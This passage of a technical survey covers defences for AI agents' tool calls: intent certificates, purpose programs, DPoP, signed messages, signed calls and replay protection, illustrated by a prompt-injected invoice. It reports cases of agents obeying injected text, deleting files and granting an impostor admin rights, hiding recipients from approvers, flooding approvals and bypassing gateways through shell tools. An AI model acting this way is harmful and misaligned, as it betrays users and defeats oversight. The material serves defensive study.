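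The gateway first uses the certificate to remove unnecessary tools from the list the model receives, so the list may not include an export tool. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate. Depending on the result, it refuses the call, asks for clarification, prepares a draft for a person to review, asks for confirmation or runs the call.

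Filtering the tool list and checking the calls are both necessary. In a small scripted test with seven attack or ambiguous tasks, filtering alone still allowed unsafe actions in two. A tool can be right for the task but called with the wrong arguments, as when a user asks to record a payment of 23.50 and the model enters 2350. Checking the calls alone stopped every unsafe action, but left high-risk tools on the list that the model did not need.

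Zhu and Wang sketch a proof that a certificate can never permit something the company's ordinary access rules forbid. The gateway requires both to allow an action, so a wrong or malicious certificate cannot widen access. Keeping the agent within the user's actual request is harder because it requires an accurate certificate and a reliable estimate of what each tool call will do.

A test of certificates written by models used 34 synthetic tasks, each run three times with each of three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B). Twelve tasks were harmless, and the other 22 contained an attack or were ambiguous.

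| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action carried out | 0 of 198 |
| Unsafe action accepted as a draft | 40 of 198 |
| Harmless task completed without review | 0 of 108 |
| Harmless task that ended as a draft for review | 36 of 108 |

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. The certificates ran on top of OpenPort, an existing gateway that already turns risky changes into drafts. In a separate scripted test of 176 cases, OpenPort without certificates also prevented every unsafe action. The trials with real models did not test OpenPort alone, so they cannot show how much the certificates contributed. The 198 trials also repeat the same 22 tasks.

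The certificates did reduce unnecessary access. In the scripted test, certificates written by the researchers removed about 76% of the tools from the model's list. No attack case left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or led the gateway to accept an unsafe call. With OpenPort alone, one or the other happened in every attack case.

The 40 unsafe drafts show where the models' certificates failed. In 24 of them, the agent proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate had no limit strict enough to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. A draft does no harm until someone approves it, but a reviewer with a long queue may approve one without reading it closely.

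A separate test of certificate quality gave each model 55 tasks. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of tasks, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Ana's certificates would usually list the right action, reading invoices, but often the wrong subsidiary or month.

The models completed none of the harmless tasks, for several reasons. In 67 of the 108 trials, the model wrote a malformed tool call, which reflects problems with the models and the interface more than with purpose checks. In the scripted test, 44 of 102 harmless cases finished without review both with and without the researchers' certificates. The certificates did lead the gateway to request clarification in 14 cases. A reanalysis of the recorded trials found that stricter rules for amounts and records would have stopped all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang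 wrote those rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may do worse on new tasks.

### Limiting what the agent keeps

An intent certificate controls which tool calls an agent makes, but not what remains in the agent's notes afterwards. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing what an agent may use as evidence from what it may release. For example, to answer "Do I have a meeting reminder?", an agent may have to read a notification that contains a name, an address and a telephone number, even though the user asked only for a yes or no. If the agent saves a summary of the notification, later steps and other agents receive details that the answer did not require.

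Purpose IR turns the user's request into a small program that specifies what may be kept. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters reads the request, but not the data, and suggests what information the task needs. A conventional compiler then checks the suggestion and builds the program from a few permitted operations. The operations can test whether something exists, count items, retrieve a value of a specified type, extract a fixed set of diagnostic fields, combine earlier results or pass results to an action. Only the operations that retrieve evidence may access the original data. The system then discards the agent's notes and builds new ones from the program's approved outputs.

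For Ana, such a program could count the September invoices that do not match the books and return their invoice numbers. The agent could read each invoice to find the mismatches, but its notes would contain only the count and the invoice numbers, so they would leave out the hidden sentence. However, Chen and colleagues tested for privacy, not for resistance to prompt injection.

They evaluated the system on 1,200 cases, split equally across three agent frameworks. In each case, every method received the same request and data. A method succeeded if its output contained the information the task required and nothing the request did not authorise.

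| Method | Kept private data out | Kept the required result | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| Fides, which restricts how information flows through an agent | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Most of the privacy benefit came from rebuilding the notes. When Chen and colleagues ran the same programs without that step, the share of cases that kept private data out fell from 99.6% to 34.9%. Specifying the purpose therefore did little unless something also enforced it on the output.

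Another test used 493 recorded sequences of agent actions from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy benchmark, to see what the agent would do next. Purpose IR produced an action that was both private and helpful in 77.3% of cases, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. It failed the privacy check in 66 cases (13.4%), many more than in the main test. Fides leaked in 4.1% of cases but was helpful in only 37.3%. A language model judged these results, whereas the main test used fixed rules.

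As with intent certificates, the difficult part is interpreting the request. Chen and colleagues prove that the output can contain only information that the program authorises, but not that the program matches what the user meant. On 300 requests that combined several pieces of information, the small model led to the correct program in 194. A model with 27 billion parameters raised this to 288. No private data got through with either model, so the errors in that test reduced usefulness but not privacy. The main benchmark contained no requests this complex, and a flat list of permitted fields would have done equally well there.

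### A permitted read and a forbidden use

A common objection is that a declared purpose is only a label. Ana's agent may read North's September invoices to reconcile them, but once the prices are in the model's context, finance-records has no control over what happens to them. The hidden sentence could lead the agent to use a separate e-mail tool to send them to a competitor. The server's log would show only proper reads for the declared purpose.

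*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes the same point about access control in general. A database read is harmless by itself, but a read followed by an external e-mail may be a data leak. A system that checks each call in isolation cannot distinguish these cases. Zhu and Wang accept this limit for their own certificates, which do not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

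Some purpose checks only confirm that a purpose has been declared. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies rejects an agent whose registration has no purpose filled in, but it never compares the agent's behaviour with the declared purpose. An agent registered for invoice reconciliation could pass and then export the whole supplier list.

An enforced purpose does more than this, because the agent cannot leak data it never received. Suppose Ana may read 40,000 records and her task needs 212. If finance-records enforces the purpose, subsidiary and month, an attacker who takes control of the agent can obtain only those 212 records from finance-records, whatever the agent does after reading them. The objection is therefore correct only about those 212 records.

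A declared purpose also makes the log more useful. If the purpose is to reconcile a month that had 212 invoices and the agent reads 1,900, an auditor has a reason to investigate. Without the purpose, the log would show only that an accounts clerk's agent had read invoices. The comparison is of little use if the model chose the purpose, since the log would then contain whatever justification the hidden sentence supplied. The auditor also makes the comparison only after the data has left.

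To prevent the leak, a gateway has to check what the agent has already read before allowing an e-mail. Kaptein and colleagues describe each policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), where *A* is the agent, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action.

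Their policy against data leaks assigns each kind of data a sensitivity level. When an agent tries to send something outside the company, the attempt's score is the highest level the agent has read so far divided by the maximum level. On a scale with a maximum of 5, where invoices are level 2 and payroll records are level 5, an external e-mail scores 0.4 after the agent has read an invoice and 1 after it has read a payslip. A company that blocks everything above 0.5 would allow the first e-mail and stop the second.

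These scores are not measured probabilities, and Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem. Their work is conceptual, with no experiments. The example also shows that sensitivity levels cannot replace a purpose. Ana's agent may need to e-mail a supplier about an error in its invoice, so the company cannot block all external messages after an invoice has been read. But the same score of 0.4 would also let the agent send the invoice to a competitor.

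The company could also attach permitted recipients to the purpose. During invoice reconciliation, the gateway would allow an e-mail only to the address in the supplier's record, and only if the agent had read one of that supplier's invoices. The gateway would have to control every tool that can send data, including any shell or web browser, or the agent could bypass it.

This would stop an e-mail to an unknown competitor, but it would not stop the agent from including one supplier's prices in a legitimate question to another, because both the recipient and the purpose would be correct. To catch that, someone would have to check the message's text before the agent sent it.

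## Tying an assertion to a key, a human message and an action

The assertion that finance-records accepts from Ana's agent at 9:00 is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it at 9:01 can use it too, until its five-minute lifetime ends.

Agents make such thefts more likely. According to *AI Identity* (2026), agents' tokens usually last longer than those a person gets by logging in, and they are more likely to pass through tool servers and other intermediaries. Static keys are also common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites Astrix Security's analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

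A server can make a stolen copy of an assertion less useful by also requiring the sender to prove that it holds a private key, include a recent message from Ana, or provide Ana's signature on the exact call.

### A key that the client keeps

Proof of possession is evidence that the presenter holds the private key to which a token is tied. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to provide it with every web request. The standard is also known as RFC 9449. For Ana's agent, it works as follows:

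1. Ana's client generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. The client asks the login service for a token. It attaches a DPoP proof, a short signed message that contains the public key.
3. The login service verifies the proof and puts a hash of the public key into the token, in a claim called `cnf`.
4. For each tool call, the client signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. finance-records verifies the proof's signature and compares its public key with the hash in the token. It then checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and this address.

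The proof for a call at 9:01 might look like this:

```
{"typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "jwk": {<public key>}}
.
{"jti": "5e0c9a71d2b8",
 "htm": "POST",
 "htu": "https://finance-records.company.example/mcp",
 "iat": 1791363660,
 "ath": "<hash of Ana's access token>"}
.
signature
```

A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a proof. If he also copies a proof, he cannot use the pair at another service, because `htu` contains the address of finance-records. He could still repeat the request at finance-records while the proof is recent, unless the server stores the `jti` values it has accepted. The address in `htu` also helps against the operator of trip-planner, the travel service, even if finance-records does not check the audience, because the proofs that the operator receives contain trip-planner's address.

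The `ath` claim matters when one client acts for several people. If the client uses the same key for Ana's token and Ben's, then without `ath`, somebody who captured a proof for Ana's token could send it with Ben's.

The protection depends on the server enforcing it. The JWT standard requires receivers to ignore claims they don't recognise, so a server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a DPoP token that arrives without a proof.

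### A thief who can use the key

If the private key is in a file that the agent's shell tool can read, a thief can copy both the key and the token, and DPoP won't stop the thief from using the token. Hardware that never releases the key prevents the key from being copied. But malicious code running inside Ana's client can still use the hardware to sign new proofs for as long as the client is online, and finance-records will accept them. Fett and colleagues conclude that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code in the client.

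Such an attacker can also have the client sign future-dated proofs to use elsewhere, because the client chooses the time in `iat`. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and uses them from another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. Even without such a value, `ath` limits prepared proofs to the lifetime of an existing token.

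The attacker who hid the sentence in the supplier's invoice needs neither the token nor the key. If that sentence leads the model to write a harmful call, Ana's client signs a valid proof for it, as it does for every call.

The proof also does not cover the body of the request. In MCP, all tool calls to a server are POST requests to the same address, and the tool's name and arguments are in the body. A proof for reading an invoice and a proof for marking one as reconciled therefore differ only in their identifier and time. HTTPS protects the body on the network, but a compromised proxy that decrypts the traffic could replace the tool call and forward the new one with the original, valid proof.

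*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) raises the more general objection that a program whose tokens are tied to its key can still be a confused deputy. A client with such tokens for both Ana and Ben can attach Ben's token to Ana's request and still correctly prove that it holds the key. The paper makes the same argument about capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem, when a program can use them outside the request that supplied them.

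### A message that the person sent

A DPoP proof shows which client sent a request, but not whether Ana asked for anything that morning. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that ties tool calls to a person's latest message. Each person shares a secret key with the gateway. When Ana sends a message, software on her side computes an HMAC over five fields:

| Field | What it prevents |
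|---|---|
| User identifier | Passing off somebody else's message as Ana's |
| Session identifier | Moving the message into another conversation |
| SHA-256 hash of the message | Changing the text |
| Nonce | Submitting the same message twice |
| Time | Delivering the message more than 300 seconds later, by default |

In symbols, the tag is *t* = HMAC(*k*, *J*(*u*, *s*, *H*(*m*), *n*, *τ*)). Here *k* is Ana's key, *H* is the hash function, and *J* encodes the five fields as JSON in a fixed order without spaces, so both sides process identical bytes.

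The gateway then connects this message to the agent's tool calls. It treats the first person whose message it verifies in a session as that session's user and rejects messages from anyone else. Each verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited time. Every tool call must name the active message, and the gateway authorises the call as if the message's sender had made it. It also checks that person's role, the call's arguments and the number of recent calls. The agent can neither read nor change the rules for these checks.

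Suppose Ana writes, "Reconcile North's September invoices", and the gateway accepts this as message 81. If the hidden sentence then tells the agent that Ben has taken over the conversation, the agent's calls must still name message 81, so the gateway applies Ana's rights and refuses access to Ben's payroll record. To act as Ben, the attacker would need his key and a new session.

However, a call that marks a false invoice as reconciled also refers to message 81. The gateway does not compare the call with what Ana wrote, and her HMAC covers only her message. Kodathala acknowledges this limit. The binding stops an attacker who claims to be somebody else, but only the rules on arguments and call rates restrict an injection that uses Ana's authority.

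The agent must not have access to Ana's key, or it could write and sign messages in her name. All calls to sensitive tools must also go through the gateway. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala recommends switching off the built-in tools, blocking all other network routes and keeping passwords on the gateway.

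### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

Kodathala took eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers tested live agents with access to e-mail, chat and a shell. He ran each scenario five times on each of 15 models and counted a failure if the model wrote the dangerous call even once. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused half the scenarios and Fable 5 refused all eight. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool on any model, and the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

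The last result shows that the outcome doesn't depend on the model, but the experiment didn't test whether the signatures identify the caller correctly. The test identified the caller to the gateway as a non-owner, and the gateway's policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. As Kodathala says, the gateway was therefore certain to refuse any call to those tools that a model wrote.

Another comparison isolates the contribution of identity. It used the nine *Agents of Chaos* cases that a gateway of this kind could be expected to stop:

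| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments, without the person's identity | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens, without rules on arguments | 0 of 9 |

In the five cases that the second design missed, somebody posed as another person and used a tool the owner legitimately needs, such as a shell. A gateway that cannot identify the requester has to allow that tool for everyone or for nobody. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, an outsider changed his display name to the owner's, and the agent deleted its files and gave him administrative access. Copying a display name does not help an attacker if the gateway accepts only signed messages.

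Kodathala built the two reduced designs himself, modelling them on the Open Agent Passport and the Agent Identity Protocol, and did not run either system's original code. The Agent Identity Protocol is also meant to work with separate access rules, so its result of zero is weak evidence of how it would perform in use.

Identity played no part in the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In its banking tasks, the injected text and the user share one identity, because the agent reads the text while working for that user. Kodathala gave the gateway a list of known payees, and it blocked all seven calls that two models directed at the attacker, as any gateway with the same list would have. The models also resisted every attack without a gateway.

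With the list in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed, which AgentDojo calls clean utility, fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The test must have included very few ordinary tasks for one payment to make that much difference. Each condition had just 20 pairs of a user's task and an attack.

In a further test, Kodathala buried an instruction to leak data in logs of up to 48,000 tokens. One of the five models refused it in the shortest log but followed it in all the longer ones. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts across the five models, because its rules do not depend on the surrounding text.

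aiAuthZ also issues a receipt for each accepted message, in the form of a QR code with an HMAC tag. After compression, resizing, screenshots and cropping, 94% of the receipts still verified on average, and none of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key passed. But even undamaged images failed 8% of the time. Because the tag is an HMAC, a receipt also cannot convince an outsider who distrusts the company.

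All these results come from a single author testing his own system, mostly on a few cases. He has released the code and records of the models' responses, so others can check the results.

### Signing the exact call

Neither a DPoP proof nor Ana's signed message contains the call that the model writes. A gateway can link Ana to the call by asking her to sign the call itself. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built such a gateway, ASU, as a follow-up to aiAuthZ (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). ASU relies on a passkey, a private key that stays on Ana's phone and that she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN.

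1. The agent proposes a call. The gateway does not run it yet, but stores a complete description of it in a standard format.
2. The gateway computes a hash of this description.
3. Ana opens a page on her phone, which the gateway sends there directly. The page shows the call.
4. If she approves, her passkey signs a challenge computed from the hash, the approval's identifier and a nonce.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and runs the description it stored in step 1. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different arguments, the gateway refuses.

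For the false invoice, a shortened description might be:

```
{"tool": "mark_reconciled",
 "effect": "write",
 "arguments": {"record_id": "invoice-0731",
               "amount": "4000.00", "currency": "EUR"},
 "principal": "ana",
 "agent": "ledger-assistant",
 "expires": 1791363900}
```

Changing any character in the call changes the hash, so Ana's signature can't be reused for another invoice or amount. The hash must cover every argument. If it covered only the tool and the amount, the agent could get approval for a genuine invoice and then swap in the number of the false one.

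Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU in 27,108 scripted trials with a fully compromised agent. When an approval covered only a session or a run, the agent's attempts to change the arguments after approval always succeeded. They never succeeded with ASU, because its gateway is designed to run only the call it stored.

Common agent frameworks often lack this property. The researchers could measure it for eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to the call, and one did so unless someone could write to its stored sessions. The other four, in LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, allowed a different call to run after approval. In CrewAI, a later software hook can alter arguments that an earlier hook approved, which the researchers considered a minor gap.

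Some existing designs bind approvals well. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to change a signed payment. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit refused any call whose hash differed from the approved one.

### What Ana sees before she signs

A correct signature does not protect Ana if the agent misleads her about what she is signing. Suppose she asks the agent to send a report to her manager, and it adds an attacker as a hidden recipient. If the agent writes the approval request, it can describe the rest of the e-mail accurately and leave out that recipient.

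ASU therefore builds the approval page from the stored call. The title lists every recipient, and the page flags any that are new. A visible marker replaces blank characters that could push text off the screen. Argument names stay in a separate section, so the agent cannot imitate one of the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

By contrast, a server can display any text it likes through elicitation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) form for asking the user a question. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted. MCP directs servers to ask sensitive questions on a separate web page instead of through the client.

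To measure the difference the page makes, Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current language models approval requests, of which 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless. They tested models because some companies already let models approve agents' actions.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The page built from the call | 98% | 16% |

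In the hidden-copy example, all 15 models approved the agent's description and refused the gateway's page. The false refusals came mostly from the test material, which had placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real text. The models gave this as the reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without those 88, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%.

The study used simple programs with assumed habits in place of human approvers. It tested 609 AgentDojo attacks in which the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's request. When the simulated approver compared the gateway's page with the task, 3% of attacks succeeded, against 54% when the agent wrote the description. But if the approver believed any visible explanation from the agent, 54% also succeeded with the gateway's page. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

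The phone made no measurable difference. A page shown by trusted software on the agent's own computer did as well, apart from one scenario in which only ASU offered to allow similar calls in future. However, none of the experiments tested a compromised display on that computer, which is when a separate phone should help. The phone also provides a signature that, unlike an HMAC, an outsider can verify with Ana's public key.

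The researchers proved ASU's main properties in Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The proofs assume that Ana decides from the page's trusted fields, that only she can register her first passkey, and that the page shows the call she signs. The last assumption is needed because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. When the researchers dropped any of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

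Ana still can't tell from an accurate page whether an invoice is genuine. If the invoice were fake, the page would correctly show `invoice-0731`, 4,000 euros and, if it is among the arguments, the supplier's name. She would have to know, or look up, that the company never ordered the goods.

### Signing a mandate once

Asking Ana about every call would soon be impractical. Ganesan proposes that she sign a mandate, a statement of what one agent key may do, and approve only the risky actions individually. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, creates a different key for each service, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and enforces the mandate.

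The mandate lists the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Ana reads a plain-language version and signs the mandate's hash with her passkey. Her mandate could let ledger-assistant read North's invoices for a month but require approval for each change to a supplier's bank details.

When the agent tries to use a service, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record called AgentData. The record contains the service's address and fresh challenge, the requested action, the mandate's hash, and a counter that must increase each time. If the action needs approval, Ana's phone shows a summary and her passkey signs the AgentData hash, so her approval covers only that action at that service.

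The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so the model cannot choose it. If the hidden sentence sends the agent to an attacker's server, the agent has no key for that server, and finance-records would reject any signature made there.

After checking the record, the service issues a short-lived access token that needs a DPoP proof. The service must also limit the token to the approved action. Otherwise, the agent could use it to make a change Ana didn't approve, because the proof does not cover the request's body.

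Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. He selected five real incidents and estimates that his design would have blocked three and contained two. In one of the three, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. He reasons that with keys in hardware, there would have been no credentials on disk to collect.

The weakest point of his design is that, as with DPoP, a thief may be able to use the key without copying it. The authenticator signs only for processes it started, but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process made a request. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. For actions on the approval list, the attacker would still need Ana's passkey.

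### What remains possible after a theft

The ties differ in what they cost Ana and in what an attacker can still do:

| Extra evidence | What a stolen copy permits | What a misled agent can still do | Interruptions for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bearer token) | Anything the token covers, until it expires | Anything the token covers | None |
| DPoP proof | Nothing without the key; with a captured proof, possibly one request to the same address | Anything the token covers | None |
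| Signed human message | At most one delivery of the same message, within 300 seconds | Anything the gateway's rules allow Ana while her message is active | None, but she must have written recently |
| Signed call | At most the call that Ana approved | Calls that need no approval, or that she approves by mistake | One for each call that needs approval |
| Signed mandate with hardware keys | Nothing without the authenticator | Permitted actions that need no fresh approval | One for the mandate, then one for each risky action |

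For the signed message, the table describes a copy of the message itself. A thief who stole the agent program's service token and learned the session and message identifiers could make tool calls as Ana while the message was active.

DPoP requires nothing from Ana after setup, so a company has little reason to leave it out where its servers support it. It protects against token theft, but only a signed call lets her stop a particular action that the agent proposes within her authority. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests on 97 harmless tasks, ASU asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task.

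Ana's task would need far more. If she has 212 September invoices and must approve each one before the agent marks it as reconciled, she would spend about 35 minutes on approvals at ten seconds each. ASU's permission for similar calls lets only amounts and free text vary, so it would not cover a different invoice number. Its default policy also requires a new approval once a user has made five changes within ten minutes. One approval could cover a list of all 212 invoices, but then Ana would have to find the false one in the list.

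She may also stop reading the prompts carefully. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who become more likely to approve with each prompt. When the gateway required approval for every action, 35% of attacks succeeded. When it required approval only for amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. These figures depend on assumptions about fatigue, not on observations of people.

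A compromised agent can exploit this by sending one request after another. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Against a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, compared with 100% without these limits.

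## Single-use assertions and the record of what has been used

A server that accepts bearer tokens cannot rely on DPoP, but it can limit the damage from a stolen assertion by accepting each one only once. A server that uses DPoP also needs to accept each DPoP proof only once.

### A copy from the log

At 9:00, the login service issues Ana's agent the assertion with the identifier `b7d1c0e4f29a`, which expires at 9:05. The client uses it to read invoice-0412. A proxy in front of finance-records logs every request, including the `Authorization` header, because a developer forgot to turn off detailed logging. At 9:01, someone who has broken into the log server copies the assertion and sends it to finance-records with a request for a different invoice.

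The stolen copy's signature is valid because the copy is identical to the assertion the login service signed. Verifying a signature is a calculation on the assertion's contents, so it gives the same result every time. The issuer, subject and audience are also correct, and the assertion doesn't expire for another four minutes. At 20 requests a second, the thief could make 4,800 calls as Ana in that time.

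A shorter lifetime reduces that number but doesn't solve the problem. The assertion must last long enough to travel from the login service to the client and on to the server, and the server has to allow for differences between clocks. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and a tolerance of 30, a copy works for up to 90 seconds after issue, which is much longer than a script watching the log needs.

### Accepting an assertion once

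To refuse the copy, finance-records has to remember that it has already accepted the original:

1. Verify the assertion's signature, issuer, audience and times. Refuse it if it has no `jti`.
2. Insert the issuer and the identifier into a store that all copies of the server share, but only if that pair is absent.
3. Run the tool call only if the insertion succeeded.
4. Keep the entry until the server would refuse the assertion as expired anyway.

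```
def handle(call, request):
    claims = verify(request.assertion)
    inserted = store.insert_if_absent(
        key=(claims.iss, claims.jti),
        keep_until=claims.exp + TOLERANCE)
    if not inserted:
        raise AlreadyUsed
    return run(call, claims)
```

Finance-records has to verify an assertion before recording its identifier as used. Otherwise, anyone who saw or guessed the identifier could send it in an invalid assertion, and finance-records would then refuse the genuine one. The record's key includes the issuer because two issuers might use the same identifier, by accident or on purpose.

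The insertion has to come before the call, or a copy of the assertion could arrive and be accepted while the first call is still running. If finance-records crashes between the insertion and the call, however, the assertion is recorded as used although the call was never made, and the client needs a new one.

A single-use assertion works only for whoever presents it first. A copy taken from a log normally arrives after the original, so it fails. But an attacker who controls the proxy can hold back Ana's request and use her assertion first. When finance-records then refuses Ana's client, the client should report the refusal as a possible theft.

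The rule also requires a new assertion for each call. If Ana's agent reads 212 invoices and marks each as reconciled, it needs 424 assertions from the login service. A company can avoid this by leaving the access token reusable and accepting each DPoP proof only once, because the client signs proofs without contacting the login service. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway uses a nonce in the same way for messages that people send.

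### Checking a proof and remembering it

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, separate these two tasks in a formal model. In their design, an agent sends a gateway a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts behind it. In slightly shortened form, the gateway's decision on a public statement *x* and its proof *π* is:

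Accept(*x*, *π*) = VerifyAuth(*x*, *π*) ∧ Fresh(*n*, *t*, *N*)

Here *n* is the request's nonce, *t* its time and *N* the set of nonces already used. Fresh is true only if *n* is not in *N* and *t* is within the permitted period. After accepting a request, the gateway adds *n* to *N*.

VerifyAuth is stateless, so any number of servers can run it without exchanging information. But they must share *N* to run Fresh, because Fresh depends on what happened earlier.

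The proof must also cover *n* and *t*. Otherwise, a thief could keep the proof and attach an unused nonce. For the same reason, `jti` must be inside the signed part of Ana's assertion.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype in which the gateway stores the nonces outside the proof system. Checking a proof, including starting a program each time, took an average of 309 milliseconds over 20 runs. They report no tests with several gateways or with copies that arrive at the same time.

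They also argue that an attacker who takes over the gateway defeats only the replay protection, because he still can't forge a proof. That helps only if something other than the gateway also checks the proofs, because the attacker can make the gateway skip VerifyAuth and approve whatever he likes.

### Two copies at the same moment

Suppose finance-records looks up an identifier in one step and records it in another. If two of its processes receive the original and the copy almost together, both can accept:

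| Time | Process with the original | Process with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Looks up `b7d1c0e4f29a` and finds nothing | |
| 1 ms | | Looks up `b7d1c0e4f29a` and finds nothing |
| 2 ms | Records it and runs the call | |
| 3 ms | | Records it again and runs its own call |

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a way to sign every MCP message. The receiver looks up the message's nonce in step 4 of the verification procedure, checks the signature in step 9 and stores the nonce in step 10. A developer who follows these steps literally leaves a gap between the lookup and the storage, during which a second copy of the message can pass the same lookup.

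The early lookup is still useful because it rejects obvious repeats before the server spends time checking the signature. But the last step must insert the nonce only if it is absent, and reject the message otherwise.

Ordinary databases can do this. In PostgreSQL, finance-records could use a table whose primary key combines `iss` and `jti`:

```
INSERT INTO used_assertions (iss, jti, keep_until)
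VALUES ('https://login.company.example', 'b7d1c0e4f29a', 1791363930)
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
```

The database reports one inserted row the first time and none after that, even if two processes send the command at the same time. finance-records must commit the insertion before it runs the call. If the two shared a transaction and the call failed halfway, the database would erase the entry but could not undo an e-mail that the call had already sent.

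### How much the server has to store

Let *L* be an assertion's lifetime and *s* the clock difference that finance-records tolerates in either direction. If the issuer stamps an assertion with time *t*, finance-records accepts it from *t* − *s*, in case the issuer's clock is ahead, until *t* + *L* + *s*, in case that clock is behind. An entry therefore stays in the store for at most *L* + 2*s*.

If finance-records accepts *r* assertions a second and deletes entries on time, it holds at most *r*(*L* + 2*s*) identifiers. For *r* = 200, *L* = 60 seconds and *s* = 30 seconds, the maximum is 200 × 120 = 24,000 identifiers, which take up 2.4 megabytes at 100 bytes each. With a five-minute lifetime, the maximum rises to 72,000 identifiers, or 7.2 megabytes, so storage space is rarely a reason to skip the check.

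It is easy to forget that the clock tolerance may need to be counted twice when deciding how long to keep nonces. By default, Sharif's proposal has a time window of 300 seconds and a clock tolerance of 60, and it requires servers to keep nonces for at least the sum, 360 seconds. Suppose a server also accepts messages stamped up to 60 seconds in the future. A message stamped 9:01 could arrive at 9:00 and remain acceptable until 9:07. If the server counts its 360 seconds from arrival, it deletes the nonce at 9:06 and would accept a copy of the message for the next minute. The server can close this gap by calculating the deletion time from the message's timestamp.

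The formula also assumes that the server limits *L*. If an issuer signed assertions valid for a year, the store would fill with entries that finance-records could not delete until the year ended, so the server should refuse lifetimes longer than it needs.

### What happens when the store is full

An attacker with his own valid key can fill the store by sending many messages with new nonces. Sharif recommends rate limits and, as a last resort, a maximum size beyond which the server discards the least recently used nonces. Discarding them makes replay possible again. If the store holds 24,000 entries and the attacker adds 1,000 a second, the server discards Ana's identifier after about 24 seconds, and a copy of her assertion works again if it has not expired. The server should instead refuse new requests when the store is full.

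Another way to save space is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure in which a lookup always finds a value that was added but sometimes gives a false match for a new one. Sharif allows it where memory is scarce. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 requests a second, finance-records would wrongly refuse about 720 requests an hour, which is too many to justify saving a few megabytes.

The server must store the identifier (`jti`), not a hash of the whole assertion. Ana's assertion has an ECDSA signature, which consists of two numbers. Anyone can replace the second number with another calculated from it, and the signature remains valid. The altered assertion has a different hash but the same `jti`, so the server can recognise it as already used only if it stored the `jti`.

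### A nonce issued by the server

So far, the sender has chosen the identifier and the issuer's clock has supplied the time. Alternatively, the server can issue the nonce. IETF's *RFC 9449*, the DPoP standard, includes this as an option:

1. Ana's client sends a request with an ordinary proof.
2. The server refuses it with the error `use_dpop_nonce` and supplies an unpredictable nonce in a response header.
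3. The client signs a new proof that contains the nonce and repeats the request.
4. The server checks that it recently issued that nonce.

The server can now determine the proof's maximum age from its own clock, so errors in the client's clock no longer matter. Proofs prepared in advance also no longer work.

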